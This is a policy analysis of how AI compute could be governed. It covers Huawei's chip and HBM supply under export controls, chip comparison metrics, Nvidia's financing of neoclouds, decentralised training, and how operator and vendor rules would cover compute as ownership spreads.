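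Chinese AI chips have relied on foreign components. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

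| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips thus depend on foreign HBM, and half use no HBM. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM are uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its HBM came from.

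Making the logic dies is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 forecast, put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while its Taiwanese rival TSMC takes about three for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC's best mass-produced process also fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

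SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 91 per cent of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). This is evidence of strong domestic demand, but it provides little evidence about AI processors because SMIC makes many other kinds of chip.

Epoch AI separates the gap between the two companies into the amount of usable HBM each has and the computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it. Counting only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage is:

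- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory makers are expanding fast, so the memory shortage eases. Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's over the same period, which cancels much of the gain. Memory controls therefore matter most now, while lithography controls, which keep SMIC on older processes, matter more by 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

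In September 2026, Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters and admitted that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Releasing the chip earlier does not increase the supply of memory, so it may improve each chip's performance more than it raises total compute.

Other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for the same inputs. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Huawei will have 62 per cent of the domestic market in 2026, Cambricon 14 per cent, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5 per cent each. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026 but needs SMIC's wafers and scarce HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

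Those market shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,090, not far below the worldwide figure for chip design. China's supply chain has its own chokepoints at Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, and the Chinese government is best placed to use them.

### Do export controls speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they created Huawei's market. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025) said that cutting off American suppliers gave Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace them and a larger market in which to do so. Nvidia says it had 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. In 2025 it had 55 per cent and Chinese designers had 41 per cent, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since put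 the company's share at zero and said that American policy has "largely backfired".

Software strengthens this argument over the long term. DeepSeek has spent months rewriting code for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. Each developer that switches exposes faults that Huawei can fix, which makes CANN more attractive to the next developer. A country whose developers have switched may not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifts the export controls.

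Defenders of the controls look at the total supply of chips rather than Nvidia's share of it. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million on aggressive assumptions, and that either figure would give it 5 per cent or less of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's computing power below 1 per cent, but it counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its American competitors.

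McGuire also calculated that if looser controls had let Nvidia sell China 3 million H200s in 2026, as he assumed they might, the chips would have provided more computing power than China could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. They would have equaled 3 million H100 equivalents, more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Huawei can take over the Chinese market while that market stays short of chips. This is roughly what happened in 2026. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out by August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new American rules are both delaying Chinese AI projects and pushing companies towards domestic chips.

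Share prices split in a similar way after the November rule. The chip designer Enflame fell 20 per cent on the day the rule took effect, and Biren fell 25 per cent six days later, 经济观察报 reported. Most Chinese designers own no factory, and the rule made foreign foundries harder to use. By 1 December, shares in Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and memory, and in Huawei's suppliers, were rising on hopes of higher demand, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. Investors apparently expected demand for domestic chips to rise and the chips to become harder to make.

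Controls more plausibly increased China's drive for self-sufficiency than caused it. By ITIF's own figures, Beijing set up semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, years before the 2022 controls. ITIF also expected the 910C to match the H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60 per cent as well.

Selling more Nvidia chips to China would do little to reduce Huawei's production now, because Huawei already sells everything it can make. It could matter later if investors financed fewer Chinese factories or developers stayed with CUDA. Until about 2028, the export controls probably remove more compute than substitution replaces. Most of that effect comes from restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment. ITIF also supports the equipment controls, which it compares to controlling "the fishing rod" instead of the fish.

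Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a different objection, that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek's models support this. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they also help developers with plenty of chips, so having more compute is still an advantage.

### Comparing unlike chips

A rule that limits or counts compute needs a common unit, and chips with different strengths make any unit less reliable. For example, the size of the gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT depends on the measure, according to figures from Epoch AI that assume prices of $40,000 and $20,000 respectively.

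| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 13,500 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 6.75 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |
| Operations per second per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 1 |

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in American export rules, counts only how fast a chip does arithmetic. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, so both have a TPP of about 8,000. The 950DT moves data two and a half times as fast as the 950PR, which makes it much better at generating a model's answers. The 950PR suits the earlier stage of inference, when the model reads the user's prompt.

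TPP can also exaggerate the difference between two chips. The Ascend 950's TPP is 3.4 times that of Nvidia's H20, but in Morgan Stanley's data the 950 produces only 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per second.

More specialised hardware would make this problem worse. Cerebras builds a processor from an entire silicon wafer, and Groq designs chips for very fast replies. Both remain niche products. Air Street Press projects 242 mentions of Cerebras and 264 of Groq in 2026 papers, against 44,715 of Nvidia, and says Nvidia acquired Groq in December. If such chips became common, officials could add thresholds for memory bandwidth or measured performance. They could also rely more on controls on named buyers, which do not depend on the chip's design.

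### What still works on operators

Most rules for operators survive a change of chip, including customer checks, incident reports and revenue tests. Thresholds based on training compute also survive, though they become harder to check. A developer that trains one model on two kinds of chip adds the results:

C = N₁P₁U₁T₁ + N₂P₂U₂T₂

A developer might train a model for 30 days on 5,000 H100s and 2,175 seventh-generation TPUs, which together have the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. If both chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run takes 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations and exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. If the TPUs achieve only 30 per cent, the total is 0.90 × 10²⁵ and the run falls below the threshold. An outside reviewer has plenty of evidence about what H100s usually achieve, but less about these TPUs because few companies run them.

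Electricity use is easier to measure than computing power but is an unreliable guide to it. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. A 100-megawatt data centre using Rubin chips could therefore have more than five times the computing power of one using Blackwell.

Chip spending is also an imperfect measure of an operator's compute. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, $1 billion pays for Nvidia B300s equivalent to about 59,000 H100s, or seventh-generation TPUs equivalent to 200,000. A rule that identified large operators by their chip spending would therefore treat Google more leniently than a rival with the same compute in Nvidia chips.

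A regulator could avoid much of this by making operators list the number and type of their chips, their power use and their spending. It could also have each new chip run a standard set of training and inference jobs. It would still have difficulty knowing whether the list is complete.

### Losing the vendor's sales records

A regulator can check Meta's declared chip count against Nvidia's invoices. Outside researchers use a weaker version of this check. Epoch AI, for example, raised its estimate of Meta's recent share of Nvidia's sales after comparing analysts' figures with capital spending.

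Google makes no sale of this kind when it installs its own TPUs in its data centres. TPUs account for almost four-fifths of Google's compute, and Epoch AI's estimate of them has an uncertainty range 1.4 million H100e wide, which is more than Oracle's entire fleet. Google could leave several hundred thousand H100e out of a report without contradicting any outside estimate.

A government with legal powers could still use Broadcom's and TSMC's production records. It could also estimate the maximum number of chips from memory supply, because every chip of a given model needs the same number of HBM stacks. Nvidia's Blackwell uses eight, for example, so 8 million stacks are enough for at most 1 million chips. The same calculation would work for a TPU if the regulator knew its design.

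These records are harder to use than an invoice from Nvidia to Meta. TSMC would have to report by customer, and an unknown fraction of dies fail. TSMC is also in Taiwan and the two largest memory makers are in South Korea, so the American regulator would need those governments' help or the power to audit Google directly. The check is weakest for Google, the largest owner of compute, largely because Google supplies its own chips, which also keeps its costs low.

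Sales of TPUs to other companies would partly restore the separate records that buyers and sellers keep. Google and Oracle will both have records of the chips Oracle buys, and Anthropic's leases have already appeared in a public filing. But these sales would create a conflict of interest, because Google would hold detailed records of purchases by companies that compete with it in AI.

### Chinese operators with Chinese chips

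The few operators that own most of the world's compute might not include the one a government is most worried about. An Alibaba data centre in China that runs Huawei chips needs no American licence for them and has no duty to report to Washington. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and by then Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least nominally, as China's main source of computing power.

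A small share of the world's compute can be enough to train a large model. At the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, about 38,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in 90 days. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 23 times that. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips shows that this figure overstates what Chinese developers can do today, but better software could change that without more chips.

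To illustrate the effect on coverage, suppose that Nvidia's share of the world's compute falls to 40 per cent, while other American designers have 45 per cent and Chinese designers have 15 per cent. The five hyperscalers own 70 per cent of all compute. This scenario is not a forecast, and it gives China a larger share than Epoch AI's estimates suggest for 2030.

| Owner | Nvidia chips | Other American designs | Chinese chips | Total |
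|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 30% | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| Other owners outside China | 10% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Chinese owners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |

In the table, a vendor rule on Nvidia and an operator rule on the hyperscalers together cover 80 per cent of compute, which includes everything the hyperscalers own plus Nvidia's chips elsewhere. The same two rules cover about 90 per cent today. If a chip's vendor were independent of its operator, the rules would cover 1 − 0.60 × 0.30, or 82 per cent, in this scenario.

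If the vendor rule covered every American designer, the formula would give 1 − 0.15 × 0.30, or 95.5 per cent, but actual coverage would be only 85 per cent because both rules miss the same 15 per cent of chips. Adding more American vendors or operators to the rules cannot raise coverage further.

The United States could still slow the growth of that 15 per cent by restricting equipment and memory, but it could not inspect the data centres or limit what their owners train, as China could. Chatham House recommends combining compute thresholds with controls on cloud access and on the use of finished models, but notes that such controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. Covering Chinese operators would therefore require regulation by Beijing, or an agreement that let each side check the other's regulation.

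Exports of Chinese chips could spread the same problem abroad. But Huawei cannot meet demand at home and has limited its foreign sales, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Reuters. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. For now, an operator in Malaysia or Brazil that wants tens of thousands of advanced chips has to buy American designs.

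## If chip supply stays concentrated while operators multiply

American sales rules can reach even a small operator if it has to buy American chips. This would matter much more if AI compute spread from a few hyperscalers to hundreds of owners. Those new owners could emerge in several ways, each posing a different problem for regulators.

| Route | Example | Problem for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
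| Neoclouds | CoreWeave, Nscale | Many more companies to check |
| State-funded national computing | Britain's Isambard-AI | The regulator and the operator may be the same government |
| Developers that buy their own chips | Anthropic's planned purchase of TPUs | No outside provider can check the developer's figures |
| Company-owned servers | Data centres cut off from outside networks | Chips cannot answer remote checks |
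| Training spread over many sites | Models trained across several continents | No single owner sees the whole run |

National programmes are small compared with the hyperscalers. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. That year, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.4 H100s, as Nvidia's B300 is, the four sites together would have the equivalent of just under 1 million H100s. Microsoft alone had the equivalent of almost 3.5 million at the end of 2025.

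### Who buys Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence of whether ownership is spreading. Since spring 2026, the company has split its data-centre revenue between hyperscalers and a group it calls "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise". The figures to July come from Nvidia's tables, and those for October come from secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

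| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | All other buyers | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 52% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Sales to the other buyers nearly tripled in the year to October 2026. But their share was still lower than in early 2024, so the recent rise partly reverses an earlier fall.

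The split also depends on how Nvidia classifies its customers. For the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia first reported $37.9 billion from hyperscalers and $37.4 billion from everyone else, but it later moved about $5.2 billion from the second group to the first. Under both classifications, the second group's share fell through 2025 and then recovered. That group also includes more than neoclouds. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* attributes its growth to AI start-ups, enterprises, governments and hyperscalers' own AI clouds.

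Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects buyers other than hyperscalers to make up roughly half of the company's data-centre business. Their share of the world's new compute would be smaller, because Google and Amazon also install their own chips. If Nvidia supplies 61 per cent of new computing power, as it did in the third quarter of 2025, and 44 per cent of that goes to these other buyers, they receive about 27 per cent of the total from Nvidia. Chips from Huawei, AMD and Google would add a few points. Owners other than the five hyperscalers already held 29 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so neoclouds can grow very fast without much changing the overall distribution.

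### Why Nvidia finances neoclouds

Hyperscalers are Nvidia's largest buyers, but they are also designing chips to replace Nvidia's. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) points out that neoclouds build no competing chips and rely on Nvidia's money to grow. A dominant vendor therefore has a commercial reason to want more operators, because many dependent customers are less able to bargain with it or leave than a few large ones.

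Many of these customers cannot borrow enough on their own. Kress told investors in August that AI clouds and model makers were often growing faster than their credit could support. According to Parekh, Nvidia's investments help neoclouds pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance, and its guarantees make it easier to borrow the rest.

Nvidia (2026) described four kinds of support in its filing for the quarter to July.

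| Commitment | Maximum | What Nvidia does |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees on AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | Pays the landlord if the neocloud defaults |
| Agreements to buy AI clouds' capacity | $36 billion | Pays for capacity the neocloud does not sell to others |
| Leases for third parties | $20 billion | Signs a data-centre lease and expects to pass it on |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's site in Ohio | $105 billion | Covers part of the rent and power bill if OpenAI defaults |

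These add up to $164.5 billion, which matches The Information's count. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, adds more than $7 billion that Nvidia has invested, or agreed to invest, directly in AI cloud companies, bringing the total to over $170 billion. Almost two-thirds of the commitments support a single campus for OpenAI, one of the world's largest users of compute, although headlines described the total as money for neoclouds. Nvidia's support for smaller operators is closer to $60 billion.

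The guarantees also cost Nvidia nothing unless a customer defaults. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) put the ceiling on guarantees at $118 billion. The OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and compute purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

In return, the Ohio site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, across about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load. Kress estimated that each generation of equipment there could amount to 1.5 million Nvidia chips. Nvidia has in effect used its balance sheet to decide which chips a major developer will run for years.

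The growth of neoclouds could stall if lenders or Nvidia become more cautious. The Australian neocloud Firmus abandoned a share listing in October 2026 after it struggled to attract investors, and Nvidia then discussed putting in hundreds of millions of dollars. Shares in three other neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell 15 to 20 per cent in one week that month. In November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in its support. Tunguz links this caution to the small fall in the other buyers' share that quarter. One quarter is weak evidence, however, and sales to those buyers still rose 18 per cent from the previous quarter.

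This financing gives Nvidia a conflict of interest when it checks its customers. If it stops supplying a neocloud that it suspects of diverting chips, the neocloud may default, and Nvidia may have to pay the landlord. But a guarantor can ask for information that an ordinary seller can't, including who the tenants are. A regulator could use that information, but it shouldn't assume that Nvidia will volunteer it.

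### Training across many sites

Operators could also multiply within a single training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two cases that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a developer connects several large clusters, while in decentralised training many independent contributors each supply some computing power. A regulator can still question the developer of a distributed run, but a decentralised run may have no owner with authority over all of it.

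Training normally requires fast links because groups of chips average their calculated parameter changes after every step, so that all of them start the next step from the same model. Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy for many steps. The sites then exchange only the net change in their parameters, combine the changes and start again from the updated model. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, synchronised once every 500 steps.

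If a training step takes s seconds, an exchange takes c seconds and the sites synchronise every H steps, the share of time they spend waiting is:

c / (H × s + c)

The changes to a model with 10 billion parameters take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds, sites that synchronise after every step spend 94 per cent of the time waiting, compared with 3 per cent for sites that synchronise every 500 steps.

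Larger models bring the problem back. With a trillion parameters, one exchange over the same connection takes almost four and a half hours, and the sites wait 76 per cent of the time even if they synchronise every 500 steps. They could compress the data, buy faster links or synchronise less often, but with less frequent synchronisation the copies would drift further apart and each step would improve the combined model less. The basic method also requires every site to have enough memory for the whole model. Contributors may drop out or send bad results.

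The runs completed so far are small by frontier standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. One was INTELLECT-1, which the American company Prime Intellect trained on about 1 trillion tokens in late 2024. A larger run, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

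- INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²²
- Covenant-72B: 6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

Meta's Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, over 600 times as many as INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European Union's compute threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's usage estimates, could have trained Covenant-72B in about half an hour using all the compute it had in December 2025, at 40 per cent utilisation.

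Decentralised training runs are growing quickly, but so are frontier runs. Compute rose about eightfold between those two decentralised runs, which were some 16 months apart. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) cites an estimate that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which would give a sixfold rise over the same period. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing fast.

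*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of small contributors could train capable models if developers can divide the work into pieces that fit on consumer hardware. This would be a problem for vendor rules as well as operator rules, because export thresholds mainly target data-centre chips. Contributors would still need to obtain chips, however, and consumer chips are a small part of Nvidia's business. Its "edge computing" division, which includes them, earned $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, against $107.6 billion from data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect low-communication training to make runs harder to detect and shut down, but they still consider export controls relevant.

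### How many firms a rule would have to bind

Suppose a government wants its operator rules to cover 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Let B be the percentage that the five largest owners hold, and assume that every other owner holds the same small percentage, a. The number of firms the rule must bind is:

5 + (90 − B) / a

The five hyperscalers held 71 per cent at the end of 2025. If the other owners had 1 per cent each, the government would also need 19 of them, or 24 firms in all. The table compares this case with two hypothetical futures. The last column assumes that a team of inspectors visits each firm twice a year for two weeks at a time and works 48 weeks a year.

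| Distribution of compute | Firms for 70% | Firms for 90% | Inspection teams for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hold 71%, others 1% each | 5 | 24 | 2 |
| Five hold 50%, others 0.5% each | 45 | 85 | 8 |
| Five hold 30%, others 0.25% each | 165 | 245 | 21 |

Even 21 teams would cost little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends each year. Staffing them would be harder, because AI companies also want to hire people who understand AI hardware. An agency would also have to find the 245 firms first, and the list would change every year.

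An increase in the number of operators need not change how many vendors a rule must cover. Nvidia and Google designed 83 per cent of the compute sold up to the end of 2025, so a vendor rule would have to cover only a few more designers to reach 90 per cent.

A rule that covers 90 per cent of compute may still leave out dangerous amounts of it. In the most dispersed case, an owner with 0.25 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e has 50,000. At 34 per cent utilisation, about 38,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The rule would leave out 40 such firms, any of which could train a model above California's threshold if its chips worked closely together. For frontier models, a regulator would do better to bind every owner above a fixed capacity than to aim for a percentage of the total. Vendors' sales records could help it find those owners.

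### Less experienced operators in more countries

A new neocloud may have thousands of chips but no compliance department. It has to learn who ultimately owns its customers, keep usable records and recognise false declarations while trying to fill its data centre before the next debt payment. A neocloud with one large tenant might fail if it turned that tenant away, whereas a hyperscaler can afford to refuse a doubtful customer.

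If one operator in twenty neglected its checks each year, a regulator would expect about one failure among 24 firms and twelve among 245. After dispersal, each failure would usually involve less compute. A lapse at Google before dispersal could affect a quarter of the world's AI compute, while lapses at twelve small operators with 0.25 per cent each would affect 3 per cent in total. Dispersal makes a very large failure less likely but gives a determined customer more careless providers to choose from.

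A customer trying to stay below a reporting limit could divide its work among several providers. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with people who split bank deposits for the same reason. The earlier reply, that only a few providers could supply frontier-scale compute, weakens as providers multiply. Five companies can compare their records in pairs with ten exchanges, but 245 would need 29,890, so a central agency would have to collect and match the records. It would also need powers over foreign providers or cooperation from their governments.

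Even a few operators can work in many countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that in October 2023, six American and Chinese cloud companies had 187 cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in 39 countries. Thirty of those countries had regions with AI chips. But only nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, and eight of those were in the United States. The study doesn't measure how many chips each region had, and it leaves out private clusters and Google's TPUs.

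The same study argues that a state can impose its rules more easily on data centres on its own territory than on those abroad. When a hyperscaler builds in Malaysia, both Malaysia and the United States can claim authority over the data centre. When a Malaysian company builds it instead, the American claim rests mainly on the chips. Spreading ownership would therefore give more governments control over some compute and the United States less direct control over the total. A smaller state might welcome this if it has no authority over the leading developers and little other influence on AI.

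But more owners does not necessarily mean more frontier developers. Neoclouds rent much of their capacity to the same large customers as the hyperscalers. CoreWeave supplies OpenAI, and Nscale has agreed to supply Anthropic. Fortune reported that Kress expected AI laboratories to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. If a hundred neoclouds serve five developers, rules on those five developers cover as many frontier training runs as before. The regulator mainly loses a simple independent check on the developers' figures, because a dozen companies may bill for the computing behind one model.

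### Counting and tracking chips after the sale

Nvidia still knows how many chips it has sold and to which direct customers, however many operators there are. TSMC's production records provide a second count. On-chip mechanisms would also reach new owners, since each chip would arrive with the function already installed. A company that bought its first 500 chips would face the same location checks as Microsoft.

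Some of the new owners' chips could not reply to a distant server, though. Kress included "air-gap data centers" among the customers she expected to drive growth, and these have no connection to outside networks, usually for security. An inspector would have to visit, or the chips would need a control that works offline.

Export officials would also have far more licence applications to review. Suppose foreign buyers together order a million chips a year, and each buyer places four orders that need a licence. Ten buyers would make 40 applications, and 500 buyers would make 2,000. For the same number of chips, officials would have to investigate 50 times as many owners and sets of tenants. The Megaspeed case shows how long even one investigation can take.

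Resale is likely to grow too. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, and as Epoch AI notes, a company's AI cluster can serve as collateral for its debts. When a borrower fails, its lenders may take the chips and sell them to whoever pays most. Parekh reported yields above 15 per cent on CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default even at one of the largest neoclouds. A wave of failures could put hundreds of thousands of chips on the second-hand market within months. Export rules would cover sales to another country and transfers within a foreign one, but they would work only if lenders and buyers knew about them and obeyed them. A registry that tracked each chip through every sale would help more than one that recorded only the first buyer.

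### Conditions on sales inside the United States

Most AI chips go to buyers in the United States, whom export law generally does not cover. If American operators multiplied, the government could not simply extend the remote-access rule to them. It would need other legal authority to make them register their chips, check their tenants or accept inspection.

Existing laws offer partial answers. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, to require developers and owners of large clusters to report to the government. The act is a plausible basis for collecting information, but a court might doubt that it allows permanent licensing of private data centres. The emergency powers behind the proposed checks on foreign cloud customers apply where a foreign country or person has an interest in the transaction, so they fit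 a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia much better than an American company training a model on its own chips.

A lasting scheme would therefore need an act of Congress. The act would have to define which chips and buyers it covered, apply its conditions to later owners, and give inspectors a lawful way to enter private premises. It would also need an appeals process, because a company that lost its permission could lose its whole business. Representative Bill Foster's planned bill to license the operation of advanced chips is the closest proposal, though its text is not yet public. The three leading bills on frontier AI in Congress instead regulate developers and their models.

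Private contracts could take effect sooner. Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI shows that a vendor can impose conditions on an American site for many years without a new law. A similar contract could require the operator to keep Nvidia's monitoring software running or to report a resale. But Nvidia chose the condition in Ohio to protect its sales, and it has no comparable reason to ask for safety measures that might send a customer to AMD. The government would have to offer an incentive or require every vendor to use the same terms.

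### Frontier training still needs large sites

Dispersal would matter less if frontier training still needed enormous buildings. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, the 38,000 H100s needed to reach California's threshold in 90 days draw nearly 50 megawatts before cooling, and the computing equipment at OpenAI's Ohio campus would draw 85 times as much. Officials can find sites this large through grid connections, planning applications and satellite images, whoever owns them. Epoch AI, working from outside the companies, has already identified dozens of the largest.

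This is a good reason to expect regulators to remain able to detect the largest training runs for some years. It applies less to runs that cross the legal thresholds but are well behind the frontier. If those 38,000 chips were spread over ten sites, each site would draw about 5 megawatts, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary computing. Training this way would be less efficient, and a reputable developer with access to a large site has little reason to do it.

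*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also reports a more radical objection from the researcher Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it in general would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. The objection is persuasive against attempts to control every use of AI, but a government that cares only about the few most expensive training runs can ignore nearly all of the world's computers.

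Detecting operators will get harder as algorithms improve, because a model that needs a 50-megawatt site today may later need only a few racks. Running a finished model already takes much less hardware than training it. If a developer releases the weights, thousands of small operators can serve copies without any of them owning a site large enough to spot in satellite images.
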